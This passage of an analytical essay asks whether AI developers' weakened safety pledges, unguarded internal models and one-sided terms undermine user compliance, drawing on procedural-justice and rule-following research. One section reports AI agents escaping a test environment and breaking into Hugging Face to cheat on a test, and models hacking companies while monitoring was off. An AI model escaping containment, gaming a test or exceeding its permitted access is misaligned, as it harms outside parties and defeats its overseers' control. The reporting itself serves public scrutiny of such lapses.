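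The other companies got less attention for similar changes. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and its leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers. The institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated.

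Competition is a real excuse, because a company that pauses alone may just lose customers to a less careful rival. But conditional promises can break down. Suppose two companies each promise to keep testing thoroughly as long as the other does. If one tests less thoroughly, or merely seems to, the other is free to stop, and then the first has no reason to start again. Thorough testing ends, even though both can truthfully say they kept their promises. The index's reviewers worry about this kind of race to the bottom.

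The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Readers may want to discount its grades accordingly. It is easier to check whether companies have weakened their promises, because they publish their frameworks.

A company that makes no safety promises can't be caught breaking one. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral have published no safety framework. Despite its retreat, Anthropic got a B-minus for its framework, the best grade of the nine companies, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. If people trusted companies according to how rarely they broke promises, the companies that had promised least would do best, and developers might be less willing to make safety promises.

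All four companies that weakened their pause promises have also reversed earlier bans on military use of their models, according to the institute. However, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude because it was worried about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and it lost the contract. A company that only pretended to care about its limits would probably have agreed to the demand and kept the contract. There is good evidence that developers have weakened their promises, but little evidence that they were insincere when they made them.

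### Unguarded models inside the company

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. OpenAI said that its safeguards had been "intentionally not enabled". Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic said they were running without the monitoring and automatic filters (classifiers) that it uses on public versions. *Fortune* reported both admissions in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

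OpenAI later revealed that its models had also got into accounts on other companies' platforms. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) then wrote to ask the company how rigorously it secures and monitors its test environments.

Gioino's report is mainly about a broader charge. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told journalists at a briefing in September that models inside AI companies often run without safeguards and haven't necessarily had much safety testing. He called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but didn't say which ones. The day before, Chan had published a paper with co-authors including senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. That paper is about the future danger that AI might rapidly speed up its own development, so the evidence for Chan's charge comes from the briefing and what the companies have admitted.

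AI companies have a good reason to remove safeguards when they test whether a model can hack. If the model refuses every request to break into a computer, testers learn very little about whether it could. Removing the safeguards looks like a double standard because the companies forbid their customers to use the same models for hacking. However, car makers also crash cars in tests while telling customers to drive carefully, and people don't consider that hypocritical.

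Car makers that turn off a safety feature for a test do so on a closed track. An AI company that turns off one protection should likewise make up for it with others, such as a secure test environment and staff who are watching. A hacking test can't work if filters block dangerous requests, but it can still run with monitoring that only alerts staff. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on public versions. OpenAI had monitoring, but it failed to flag what the agents were doing. The companies had a good reason to make an exception but took too little care with it, which is negligence more than hypocrisy.

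Using a new model for everyday work inside the company is harder to excuse, because an employee who writes software with it isn't testing how dangerous it is. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, so others may be doing the same or worse. Google DeepMind has since extended its safety framework to cover internal use.

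The Hugging Face attack shows why customers might resent the difference. According to an earlier *Fortune* report that Gioino links to, Hugging Face used Chinese open-source AI to fend off the attack after the guardrails on American models got in the way. The attacker, meanwhile, was running without safeguards. OpenAI surely didn't intend this, but a security engineer who remembers it may be less patient the next time a chatbot refuses to help.

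The same incidents also make the developers' warnings more believable. Some people had suspected that talk of dangerous models was marketing, but then the models broke into real companies. Users learn that the developers are less careful than they had hoped and that the danger is greater than they had thought. The first conclusion weakens a user's reasons to follow a rule against hacking, while the second strengthens them.

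OpenAI has also paused training twice in three months after such escapes, according to Gioino. Pausing is expensive, so the pauses are some evidence that the company takes the danger seriously.

### Rules that could shut out rivals

When a large AI company calls for regulation, critics often suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its own interests. A rule can favor large companies without mentioning their competitors. Suppose that every new model needs an audit costing $5 million. A company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on one audit, whereas a company with $10 million would spend half. Rules can also be impossible for makers of open-weight models to follow. For example, a developer required to withdraw a model after an accident cannot do so if thousands of people have already downloaded it.

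Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models' weights, made this kind of complaint to Axios after finishing last in the index. It warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. Mistral has an interest too, because it would gain from rules that favoured open models. The index's reviewers also thought it consistently played down serious risks.

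The complaint has some merit. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, using as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. If the three companies wrote the tests, they could choose ones that their own models passed easily. *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (MLex, 2026) describes a separate proposal by OpenAI for a federal system built on existing state laws and a stronger government testing centre. That would leave more decisions to officials, who can also be lobbied but don't sell competing models.

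Much of the companies' lobbying is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture, however. OpenAI opposed SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, and the Future of Life Institute describes Google as "largely uncooperative on policy". The reviewers mainly complain that leaders talk about danger in public while their companies resist binding rules. This is a simpler form of hypocrisy than a secret plan to crush small rivals, and there is better evidence for it.

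SB 53 would also do little to hurt small rivals, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic supported the law, which would have been a strange choice if it mainly wanted to burden start-ups. But the law mostly requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework Anthropic already had, so the company gave up little by supporting it. Anthropic's support for chip export controls is more clearly self-serving, because the controls hold back some of its strongest competitors, though it says openly that it wants America to stay ahead.

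The best reply to the charge is that a rule can help its backer and still be right. The car-seat manufacturer in the previous section would profit from a law requiring child seats, but the seats would still save children. A company's stake in a rule is a good reason to check its argument more carefully, but the check has to be about the rule. It is useful to ask whether people with nothing to sell support it. The index's reviewers don't sell AI models, and they want OpenAI's safety thresholds to be measurable and enforceable from outside, so the case for binding standards doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives.

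Another sign of capture is a rule that shuts out more competitors than safety requires. If any qualified laboratory could test a model, a small company could shop around for an affordable test. If only a body run by its three largest competitors could do so, they could delay its product or learn about it in advance. If the large companies insisted on such a body when qualified laboratories would catch the same dangers, the suspicion of capture would be well founded. It is too early in the talks to tell.

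### Terms that bind users more tightly than providers

Pandit and colleagues examined whether contracts for AI services treat consumers fairly. They chose two services from large, established technology companies (Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot), two from prominent newer American companies (ChatGPT and Claude), and two from companies outside the United States (DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat). They collected 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025 and read them from the point of view of a consumer in the European Union.

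Four people worked in pairs, with a different pair for each of the six services. Each member of a pair separately answered 59 questions about the service's terms, such as who is liable for a harmful answer. In 86 cases, the two answers differed or one person had missed something. A team member with experience of legal terms settled each case with the pair. This makes the results more reliable than one person's impression, though that team member's judgement influenced them a lot.

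All six providers make users solely responsible for their prompts and the model's replies. If a chatbot's output infringes copyright, the terms put the liability on the user, who can't see how the company trained the model or what hidden instructions the model was given. None of the providers accepts liability for outputs, guarantees their accuracy, or explains how users could keep them within the rules. Every provider can suspend or close an account for a violation, but none says clearly which violations lead to which penalty.

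The providers' bans on distillation look one-sided, given the rights they keep over users' conversations. Five providers say they train on users' conversations unless the user opts out, and this applies to paying customers too. Google's terms don't mention such training, but Pandit and colleagues didn't examine Google's privacy policy, because it isn't part of the terms. Anthropic keeps the right to train on a conversation that a user has rated with a thumbs up or down, even after the user opts out.

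Microsoft was the only provider to state in its terms that conversations may be used for advertising. Mistral forbids customers to report serious incidents to the authorities unless AI law requires it, even though the company complains about decisions made behind closed doors. However, it is the only provider that lists in detail the outside companies with which it shares data. DeepSeek has the most generous rule on outputs, but its terms are governed only by Chinese law, wherever the customer lives.

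The most serious mismatch is between these terms and what the companies say about safety. Several of them say they are carefully managing a dangerous technology, yet their contracts make customers responsible for what it does. The companies could reply that they can't supervise millions of users and that a user who asks for a fake invoice should take the blame for it. That is reasonable when somebody deliberately misuses a model, but much less so when an innocent question produces a harmful answer, because only the company could have prevented it.

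The ban on training is easier to defend, at least in part. Pandit and colleagues accept that a company may need to stop competitors from copying its model, but object that the bans made no exception for hobbyists and that the terms didn't explain the reason for them. OpenAI's November 2026 policy, described earlier, has since addressed some of these objections. A company that trains on its customers' writing by default and forbids them to train on its model's writing still has a double standard, unless it can show that their copying would do more harm than its own. It could perhaps show this for a large competitor, but it would struggle to do so for a student's small experiment.

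Pandit and colleagues didn't compare AI services with other online services, and they acknowledge that ordinary terms of service have many of the same problems. Consumers have put up with one-sided contracts for music, maps and email for years, so AI developers may be no worse than the rest of the industry. But AI developers ask more of their customers. A music service mostly wants them to pay and not to share their passwords, while an AI developer also wants them to check a model's medical advice and not to misuse the model where nobody can see.

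## Procedural justice: does fair treatment make people obey?

Hypocrisy can erode compliance by making a developer's rules seem less legitimate only if legitimacy affects what people do. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from research on procedural justice, which is fairness in how an authority makes and applies its rules. This research is mainly about the police. The psychologist Tom Tyler set out its leading theory in his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*.

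### From fair treatment to a duty to obey

According to Tyler, people who feel that an authority treats them fairly come to see it as legitimate. They then feel a duty to obey it, so they follow its rules even when nobody would catch them. Suppose a police officer stops a driver for speeding. He explains why the limit is low on that road, listens to her account and fines her anyway. She is annoyed about the money but thinks he did his job properly. A month later, she slows down on the same road at night because she feels she ought to obey the limit, even though there are no police around to fine her.

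Tyler's research suggests that people judge the fairness of an authority's procedure separately from whether it decides in their favour, and that they accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the procedure was fair.

Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Legitimacy in Policing*, divide procedural justice into four elements. All four can come up when a librarian deals with an overdue book:

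- Voice is a chance to speak before the authority decides. The librarian asks why the book is late, and the reader explains that she was in hospital.
- Neutrality means applying the same rules to everybody, without favouritism. The librarian would charge her own brother the same fine.
- Respect means treating people politely and with dignity. The librarian doesn't scold the reader in front of the queue.
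- Trustworthy motives are a sincere concern for the people affected. The librarian says that other readers are waiting for the book, and the reader believes that this is the real reason for the fine.

Hypocrisy mostly damages neutrality and trust in motives. A librarian applies a double standard if she never fines her friends, and she hides her motive if she justifies fines by talking about waiting readers but only wants the money. She could do both while listening patiently and being polite. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* lists honesty and transparency among the signs of trustworthy motives, and a hypocrite would struggle to show either.

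Researchers disagree about why people care about procedure. People may want a say because it gives them some influence over the result. Tyler puts more weight on belonging, arguing that people take fair treatment as a sign that they are valued members of the community the authority represents. If he is right, fair treatment should matter less when it comes from an outsider, which is how many users probably see an AI company.

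### How strong the links are

*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combined 64 studies of authorities such as police, courts, prisons and tax offices. The studies covered 95 samples and more than 112,000 people, and yielded 196 correlations. The average correlation was 0.47 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, 0.14 between legitimacy and compliance, and 0.10 between perceived fairness and compliance.

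The correlation of 0.14 between legitimacy and compliance is small. If both follow a bell curve, about 54 per cent of people with above-average belief in legitimacy would also be above average in compliance, compared with about 46 per cent of everyone else. The correlation of 0.47 between fairness and legitimacy is much stronger, and the equivalent figures would be 66 and 34 per cent. But part of that link may come from how researchers measure the two. People who tell a survey that police officers are fair will probably also say they trust them, because the questions are so similar.

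These figures suggest an even smaller effect for hypocrisy than the invented ones in the first section. If perceived hypocrisy is as closely linked to legitimacy as perceived unfairness is, the same calculation gives it a correlation with compliance of −0.47 × 0.14, or about −0.07. Hypocrisy would then account for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in compliance.

The averages combine results for very different laws, and the real effect could be larger for acts that don't seem wrong in themselves, such as speeding and probably distillation. In the meta-analysis, the correlation between legitimacy and compliance was 0.35 for Scottish drivers and 0.37 for Dutch traffic offenders, but these are only two samples, and both measured intended compliance. Legitimacy also predicted compliance somewhat better in the seven samples that followed people over time, with an average correlation of 0.225.

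A later meta-analysis of 123 policing studies, with 200,966 people, found a similar average correlation of 0.41 between fairness and legitimacy. Social identity, meaning how far people identify with the police or with the community the police represent, was almost as closely linked to legitimacy, with a correlation of 0.39. People who thought the police were fair also identified with them more, as Tyler's theory predicts, but identification accounted for only about 15 per cent of the link between fairness and legitimacy. There was no clear evidence that fairness mattered more to people who identified strongly with the police. This is mildly encouraging for any authority that people regard as an outsider, though the result is based on only 11 samples.

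Correlations can't show what would happen if an authority started to behave more fairly. Mazerolle and colleagues therefore collected 41 evaluations of police programmes that aimed to improve legitimacy or used at least one of the four elements. In the eight evaluations that measured compliance or cooperation, the programmes raised the odds of it by 62 per cent on average. If half of people complied under ordinary policing, about 62 per cent would comply under the programmes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.13 to 2.32, where 1 would mean no effect.

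For legitimacy, the odds ratio was almost as high, at 1.58, but the interval ran from 0.85 to 2.95. The seven evaluations are therefore compatible with anything from a slight loss of legitimacy to a very large gain, so Walters and Bolger go too far when they write that the programmes "did nothing to enhance legitimacy beliefs".

The result still matters for the theory, because Tyler says that fairness improves compliance by making authorities seem more legitimate. If the programmes improved compliance but left legitimacy unchanged, they must have worked in some other way. Perhaps people cooperate in return for courtesy, or better understand what the officer wants. A developer could then improve compliance by writing clear, polite messages, whatever people thought of its right to make rules, and hypocrisy would matter less than the argument implies. The evaluations are too imprecise to confirm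 this or rule it out.

Only four of the 30 documents that Mazerolle and colleagues used described randomised experiments. Half of the compliance evaluations came from a single project in Canberra, which changed much more than an officer's manner because it let offenders meet their victims instead of going to court.

### Whether fairness causes compliance

In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that research had not shown that fair policing makes people more law-abiding. *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2020) reviewed newer studies and reached a similar conclusion. One of Nagin and Telep's objections, as Trinkner et al. (2019) explain it in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, is that the causation may run the other way. People who already accept the authority of the police may see the same officer as fairer than others do. People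 who obey the law may also think better of the police, perhaps because officers seldom have reason to suspect them.

Some evidence supports this objection. Walters and Bolger describe an earlier study by Walters of young men with long records of delinquency. The men's belief in legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but how fair they thought the authorities were at 18 didn't predict their belief in legitimacy at 19.

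People's existing opinions of an AI developer could easily affect both how fairly they think it treats them and whether they follow its rules. Suppose an AI company sends two programmers identical emails closing their accounts. One has trusted the company for years and assumes it had a good reason. The other has long thought it greedy, takes the email as proof, and opens a new account under a false name. A survey would show a correlation between perceived unfairness and defiance, although both programmers were treated the same and the second one disliked the company before the email arrived.

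Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the fairer treatment. In a well-known trial in Queensland, Australia, police set up roadblocks to test drivers for alcohol. According to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial*, the ordinary test took less than 20 seconds. At 30 of the 60 roadblocks, chosen at random, officers used a longer script that covered all four elements. They told drivers the stop was random, explained their concern about drunk driving, asked for views on police work and thanked drivers at the end.

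Drivers who heard the script thought the stop was fairer and were more satisfied with it. About 17 per cent of them said it had changed their view of the police, compared with 12.5 per cent of the other drivers. The survey didn't record whether their view had improved, and only 13 per cent of the 21,000 drivers who received it sent it back. Drivers who heard the script also reported more compliance, but only with police instructions during the stop. Most people presumably obey at a roadblock staffed by six to ten officers, so the trial is a poor guide to how they drive when no police are there.

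MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat the trial in Scotland and got worse results. They paired up 20 road-police units and randomly chose one unit in each pair to use a checklist of messages and hand out a leaflet. Drivers' ratings improved in the units that carried on as usual but not in the checklist units, so perceived fairness and satisfaction fell relative to the usual practice, although the evidence for this was weak. Legitimacy did not change significantly. The response rate was only 6.6 per cent, and at least 80 per cent of the answers about the stop were positive, which left little room for improvement.

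Before the trial, Scottish officers already explained their stops and tried to reassure worried drivers. The checklist may have made these conversations less natural. A developer that adds a line about valuing its users to every refusal could well make its refusals sound less natural too.

The Scottish result is weaker evidence against Tyler than it looks. The checklist failed to make officers seem fairer, so the trial couldn't show what greater fairness would have done for legitimacy. In a thesis that analysed data from this trial and several other experiments, Posch concluded that procedural justice has a central role.

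Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, ran a more demanding trial in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly divided 120 high-crime streets into two groups and gave the officers assigned to one group 40 hours of training in procedural justice. Observers who didn't know which officers were trained rode along on 129 shifts. They saw the trained officers give people more of a say and disrespect them much less often.

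The trained officers made over 60 per cent fewer arrests. People on their streets were less likely than those on the comparison streets to say that the police harassed residents or used too much force. Police recorded 14 per cent fewer crimes on the trained officers' streets than on the comparison streets. Fewer arrests can lead to fewer recorded crimes, but the drop in recorded crime was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests anyway. Residents' calls to report crime didn't fall significantly.

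Residents' belief in the legitimacy of the police hardly changed. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings don't support Tyler's account of how fairness works. They suggest that legitimacy may have stayed the same because officers without the training still did about half of the policing on the streets. That is possible, but residents did notice less harassment, so they were aware of at least some change in how the police behaved.

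The training improved voice, neutrality and respect, but had no clear effect on how trustworthy observers found the officers' motives. Hypocrisy would probably do much of its harm by reducing trust in an authority's motives, so a scandal that destroyed that trust might reduce legitimacy more than a training course can raise it.

According to *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026), researchers increasingly use vignettes, which are short descriptions of an imagined encounter with the police. Like the experiments on fictional hypocrites, vignette studies can show what changes people's opinions but not whether anyone would disobey.

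Nagin and Telep think fair treatment is valuable in its own right and should be expected to have only a modest effect on compliance. This seems a sensible reading of the evidence. People who see an authority as legitimate obey it slightly more, but none of these trials shows that a change in legitimacy alters what people do when nobody is watching.

### Private companies as authorities

Social media companies resemble AI developers more than police forces do. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, surveyed 10,487 people who had recently broken one of Twitter's rules, then used the company's records to see what they did over the next 90 days. People who felt that Twitter had treated them fairly were less likely to break the rules again, even after accounting for their past violations. The link was very weak, with a coefficient of −0.05,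 and here too fair treatment may not be the cause. Someone who likes Twitter may be both more forgiving when it removes a post and more careful afterwards.

Only 1.6 per cent of these people said they had wanted to hurt someone, while nearly a third had thought their post was appropriate. One in ten didn't know that Twitter had rules. A clear explanation could improve the behaviour of such people without changing their view of the company.

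An experiment on Facebook provides better evidence about causes. Researchers randomly selected some users whose posts Facebook had removed and sent them a message about the fairness of its procedures. Those users were less likely to break the rules again than users who got no message. A private company can therefore improve compliance by communicating with people who have broken its rules. The message may have made Facebook seem more legitimate, but it may also have reminded users that somebody was checking their posts.

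AI developers differ from the police in ways that could weaken these effects. Katsaros and colleagues point out that a state has a kind of built-in legitimacy that private companies may lack. Voters can remove the government that employs the police, but users of an AI model have no such power over its developer. Users do agree to the company's terms, and people generally think they should keep agreements, but hardly anyone reads the terms first.

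A developer's authority may therefore depend more on its expertise. People might follow a rule about dangerous biology because they assume the developer understands the danger better than they do. Hypocrisy could still undermine this kind of authority by making the developer's warnings less believable.

Users can also leave. Someone who thinks her local police are unfair can't switch to another force, so her resentment is likely to affect how she behaves towards them. A customer who thinks OpenAI is unfair can move to Claude or download an open-weight model. Compliance among OpenAI's remaining users might even rise because the most resentful ones have gone, but safety would suffer if those who left moved to a model with weaker safeguards. Leaving doesn't help someone who wants to distil the strongest model available, since doing so means using that model and breaking the rule. It also does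 little for someone who objects to a rule that almost every provider has.

Most users never deal with a developer's staff. They see a refusal, an automatic warning or an email about their account, which makes respect hard to convey and leaves little room for voice unless the company offers a proper appeal. People who download an open-weight model may have no contact with its maker. They can still judge the company's neutrality and motives from the news, and stories about double standards will affect that judgment. The Queensland and Scottish trials changed conversations between officers and drivers, so they are a poor guide to judgments people form without talking to anyone at the company.

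The residents in the trial by Weisburd and colleagues were in a position more like that of AI users, because many of them were probably judging how officers treated other people. They saw the officers' behaviour improve without becoming more convinced that the police were legitimate. AI users might likewise give a company credit for handling complaints better and still doubt that it had any right to forbid distillation.

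Katsaros and colleagues also expect people to care more about outcomes, and less about procedure, when they deal with outsiders. The policing studies don't clearly confirm this, but even people who dislike their local police usually share a country with them. A programmer in China who breaks an American company's rules may share neither a country nor a community with it, so a polite explanation is unlikely to make her feel that she belongs.

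Fair procedures can also win compliance with a bad rule. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that tactics for gaining compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as proof that they work. A developer could listen to its users, answer them courteously and explain itself well, and so persuade more of them to comply with a restriction that mainly protects its sales and makes nobody safer.

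## When rule-makers break their own rules or are distrusted

The policing trials tested whether better treatment makes people obey, but not what happens when an authority breaks a rule it expects others to follow. The closest real case was in England in 2020, when the prime minister's chief adviser appeared to break lockdown and kept his job. Economists and psychologists have also run experiments in which people can disobey without being punished, varying who set the rule, how it was chosen, and whether other people were breaking it.

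### The Cummings affair

On 22 May 2020, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* reported that the government adviser Dominic Cummings had travelled 420 kilometres during lockdown to a family estate with his child and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. Other senior figures who had broken the rules had promptly apologised and resigned, but Cummings did neither, and the government defended him.

Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020) measured the damage to confidence in government in *The Cummings effect*, a letter to the *Lancet*, using a survey that had started before the story broke. They collected 220,755 responses from 40,597 people between 24 April and 11 June. People in England rated their confidence in the central government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7, while people in Scotland and Wales rated their own devolved governments.

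Confidence in government began to fall in England on 22 May and fell fastest around 25 May, when Cummings made a televised statement. It hadn't recovered by the middle of June. Scotland and Wales saw no similar fall. Confidence in the health service and in access to food and medicine didn't fall either, so general gloom about the pandemic is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that the affair reduced trust in the government. But trust in a government's ability to handle a pandemic is only part of legitimacy, because people can think ministers are incompetent and still accept that they are entitled to close pubs.

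The evidence about behaviour is much weaker. Compliance with the guidelines was already falling before 22 May. Over the next three weeks, the gap in compliance between England and the other two nations widened, as we would expect if Cummings had set a bad example. However, the government had announced on 10 May that England would start to reopen, while Scotland and Wales kept their restrictions and their message. People in England may have become less careful because of that announcement. The result for confidence is less open to this objection, because confidence in England had stabilised, and even risen slightly, in the fortnight before the story broke.

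*Public compliance and COVID-19* (Jackson, Bradford and colleagues, 2020) reports on an ongoing survey of just over 1,000 people in ten cities across England, Scotland and Wales, which asked about Cummings in early June. Almost everyone had heard the story. Of those who had, 84 per cent called his actions unjustified and 68 per cent said they were angry. Among all participants, 84 per cent agreed that people in power bend the rules when they need to, but only 16 per cent said it was all right to do so themselves.

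Those 16 per cent matter because people who felt free to bend the rules reported less social distancing, were less willing to cooperate with contact tracers, and were more likely to think that people in power bend the rules. The affair could therefore have reduced compliance by making people cynical, since people who see the prime minister's adviser exempt himself from a rule may exempt themselves too.

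People who were angry with Cummings, by contrast, reported more social distancing and were less likely to think that they could bend the rules. Jackson and colleagues suggest that he may have become an "anti-role model". Someone furious that he drove across the country while she stayed at home may be more determined not to act like him.

Both patterns could have other causes. People who had missed a relative's funeral to obey the rules had the most reason to be angry, so their obedience may have caused their anger. People who had been visiting friends all along had a motive to say that everybody bends the rules. It is also unsurprising that those who think they may bend a rule report bending it more often.

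The survey's wording is also a problem. Respondents had to say how often they had kept their distance "since the authorities took measures to stop the spread", a period of more than two months. The public had known about Cummings's trip for less than two weeks of that time, so most of the behaviour respondents described came before the scandal. Their answers also left little room to detect differences, since at least 90 per cent said they kept their distance often or very often in each situation the survey covered, and some of them were probably exaggerating.

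The survey also measured belief in the legitimacy of the law, for instance by asking whether obeying the law ultimately benefits everyone. This belief predicted social distancing in June, but not compliance with the stricter lockdown in April and May. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such general attitudes matter more when rules become complicated and unclear. Usage policies often require much more interpretation than "stay at home". A programmer deciding whether her project counts as a substitute for OpenAI's products may or may not give the company the benefit of the doubt.

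Anger probably makes people more obedient only if they already believe in the rule. In the June survey, 93 per cent said it was very or extremely important to the National Health Service that everybody stick to social distancing, so they could be angry with Cummings for endangering other people. Someone who is angry that an AI company's agents broke into other companies' systems may likewise become more careful about hacking. But few people think that distillation endangers lives, so someone who is angry that a company trained its models on pirated books has much less reason to respond by obeying its ban on distillation.

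### How rule-breaking spreads

An experiment on the effect of a bad example needs a rule that people can break for gain without harming anyone else. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, used a simple traffic-light game. Participants moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line, starting with 20 units of money and losing one every second. On the way they reached a red light, where the rule in the instructions was to wait for green. Waiting cost them about half of what they could have earned. They were anonymous, and nobody punished them for going through on red.

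Even so, 70 per cent of participants waited. In a version where the researchers first checked that participants understood how much waiting would cost, 58 per cent waited. Gächter and colleagues consider four reasons why people follow rules: respect for rules as such, rewards and punishments, expectations about what others do and approve of, and concern for anyone whom a violation would hurt. Only respect for rules and expectations about others apply in the basic game. In follow-up experiments, just under a quarter of people said they would wait however many others broke the rule, or however few disapproved of breaking it. Many of the rest were influenced by other people.

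To test that influence directly, the researchers let participants watch the recorded moves of up to six earlier players. Among participants who played a second time alone, 77 per cent waited at the red light. Seeing one rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered that share by about 8 percentage points. When all six others drove through the red light, 55 per cent of participants still waited. Seeing everyone else obey produced no clear increase.

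Most real violations vary in severity. A developer can skip one safety test or all of them, and a student can copy a few hundred of a model's answers or a few million. Molleman, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, therefore let people choose how badly to break a rule. Their 750 American participants saw a light move along a row of 100 squares. The rule was to pick the square that lit up most brightly, but squares farther to the right paid more. Each participant chose a square, saw which one an earlier player had picked, and then chose again.

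The researchers scored these choices from 0 (obeying the rule) to 1 (taking the best-paid square). After participants saw a major violation, their own scores rose by 0.15 on average. Scores rose by 0.05 after a minor violation and fell by only 0.01 after an example of obedience.

The experiment took place four days before the 2024 presidential election, and participants knew whether the earlier player was a Democrat or a Republican. Bad examples from participants' own party did the most harm, although Molleman and colleagues had expected good examples from that party to help limit the damage. Compared with an obedient example, a major violation raised participants' scores by about 0.22 if the violator belonged to their own party and 0.15 if not.

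This result casts some doubt on the idea of the anti-role model, because even a political opponent's violation made people break the rule more. But the opponent in the experiment was an anonymous person who had picked a better-paid square. Participants had little reason to be angry at him because, unlike Cummings, he hadn't worked for a government that was telling everyone else to obey, and he hadn't put anyone in danger.

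In 4.4 per cent of trials, participants went further than the minor violation they had just seen. The researchers then simulated a group of 100 people who repeatedly copied one another as the participants had. Even this rare escalation could turn a mostly obedient group into one where nearly everyone broke the rule. When the researchers added people who always obey or always cheat, in the proportions found in the experiment, the group settled at a moderate level of rule-breaking. The simulation assumes that people would go on responding as they did in a brief experiment, so its results are better read as possibilities than as predictions.

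These experiments tested the influence of equals, and an AI company isn't its users' equal. If the results carry over, a programmer will be influenced more by other programmers who distil models than by news of what OpenAI has done. AI companies are one another's equals, though, so when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development, its rivals saw a peer retreat from a demanding standard. The experiments suggest that such an example could do more harm than the original promise did good. However, the promise did encourage rivals to write safety frameworks, and companies presumably have more strategic reasons than individuals for copying each other.

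### Rules set by political opponents

People can also distrust a rule-maker without having seen them break the rule. In *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society*, Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects compliance by telling Americans that a supporter of the other party had chosen the rule. The experiment ran in several rounds between May 2024 and April 2025, with 8,340 participants.

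They used a "coins task", which is similar to the traffic-light game but more abstract. Each participant sees 20 coins, worth 10 pence each, and one disappears every second. She can press the space bar to stop the countdown and keep the remaining coins. The rule is to press it only after a minus sign on the screen changes to a plus, which happens after 12 seconds. A participant can keep all 20 coins by ignoring the rule, but at most 8 by following it. Nobody else gains or loses either way.

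When the instructions didn't say who had chosen the rule, so that it seemed to come from the researchers, 57.8 per cent of participants followed it. That fell to 52.6 per cent when a supporter of their own party had chosen it and 52.3 per cent when a supporter of the other party had. The last two figures differ by 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, estimated from the sample sizes. Which party the rule-maker supported therefore had little effect on compliance, even though participants felt far closer to their own party than to the other.

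The researchers got modestly more compliance than the other rule-setters, a difference of about 5 points. Participants may have thought that the people running a study had more right to make its rules, or may have wanted to please them.

Suri and colleagues found that compliance was related to how close people felt to the rule-setter. Participants showed how close they felt to a person like the rule-setter by moving two circles together or apart. Of those who felt relatively close, 55.7 per cent followed the rule, compared with 50.3 per cent of those who felt distant. The researchers think it plausible that distance reduces compliance, but they didn't vary closeness in the experiment, so they can't prove it. The gap was also at least as large when the rule-setter was a stranger whose politics participants didn't know, which counts against this explanation. These participants had almost nothing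 on which to base a feeling of closeness, so their answers probably reflected how they feel about people in general. People who feel close to strangers may also be more inclined to follow rules, whoever makes them.

*Trump Ante Portas* (Feldhaus, Reinhardt and Sutter, 2024) reports a somewhat similar experiment with a different result. In it, 1,298 supporters and opponents of Donald Trump made choices about money after another participant had restricted their options. For example, they could normally choose between 30 cents now and a dollar in a month, but the other participant had ruled out the dollar. They could pay 10 cents to remove a restriction.

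In the first of two experiments, participants removed 52.3 per cent of the restrictions imposed by someone who shared their view of Trump, and 61.5 per cent of identical restrictions imposed by someone who didn't. The difference was smaller in the second experiment, but in the same direction.

Participants' beliefs about motives seem to explain the difference. When an opponent had restricted their choices, they were less likely to think he wanted to protect them from bad decisions and more likely to think he wanted to harm them or enjoyed feeling powerful. Once Feldhaus and colleagues took these beliefs into account, whose side the person was on no longer mattered. In the first experiment, the belief that he wanted to do harm didn't clearly predict whether people removed a restriction. Beliefs about whether he was trying to protect them and whether he liked power mattered more.

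The researchers asked about motives after participants had chosen, so some people may have thought of a bad motive to justify what they had done. But the suspicion had some basis. When participants in the first experiment were later able to impose the same restrictions on future participants, 16 per cent wanted to restrict people who shared their view of Trump, while 32 per cent wanted to restrict people who didn't.

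### Rules chosen by a corrupt vote

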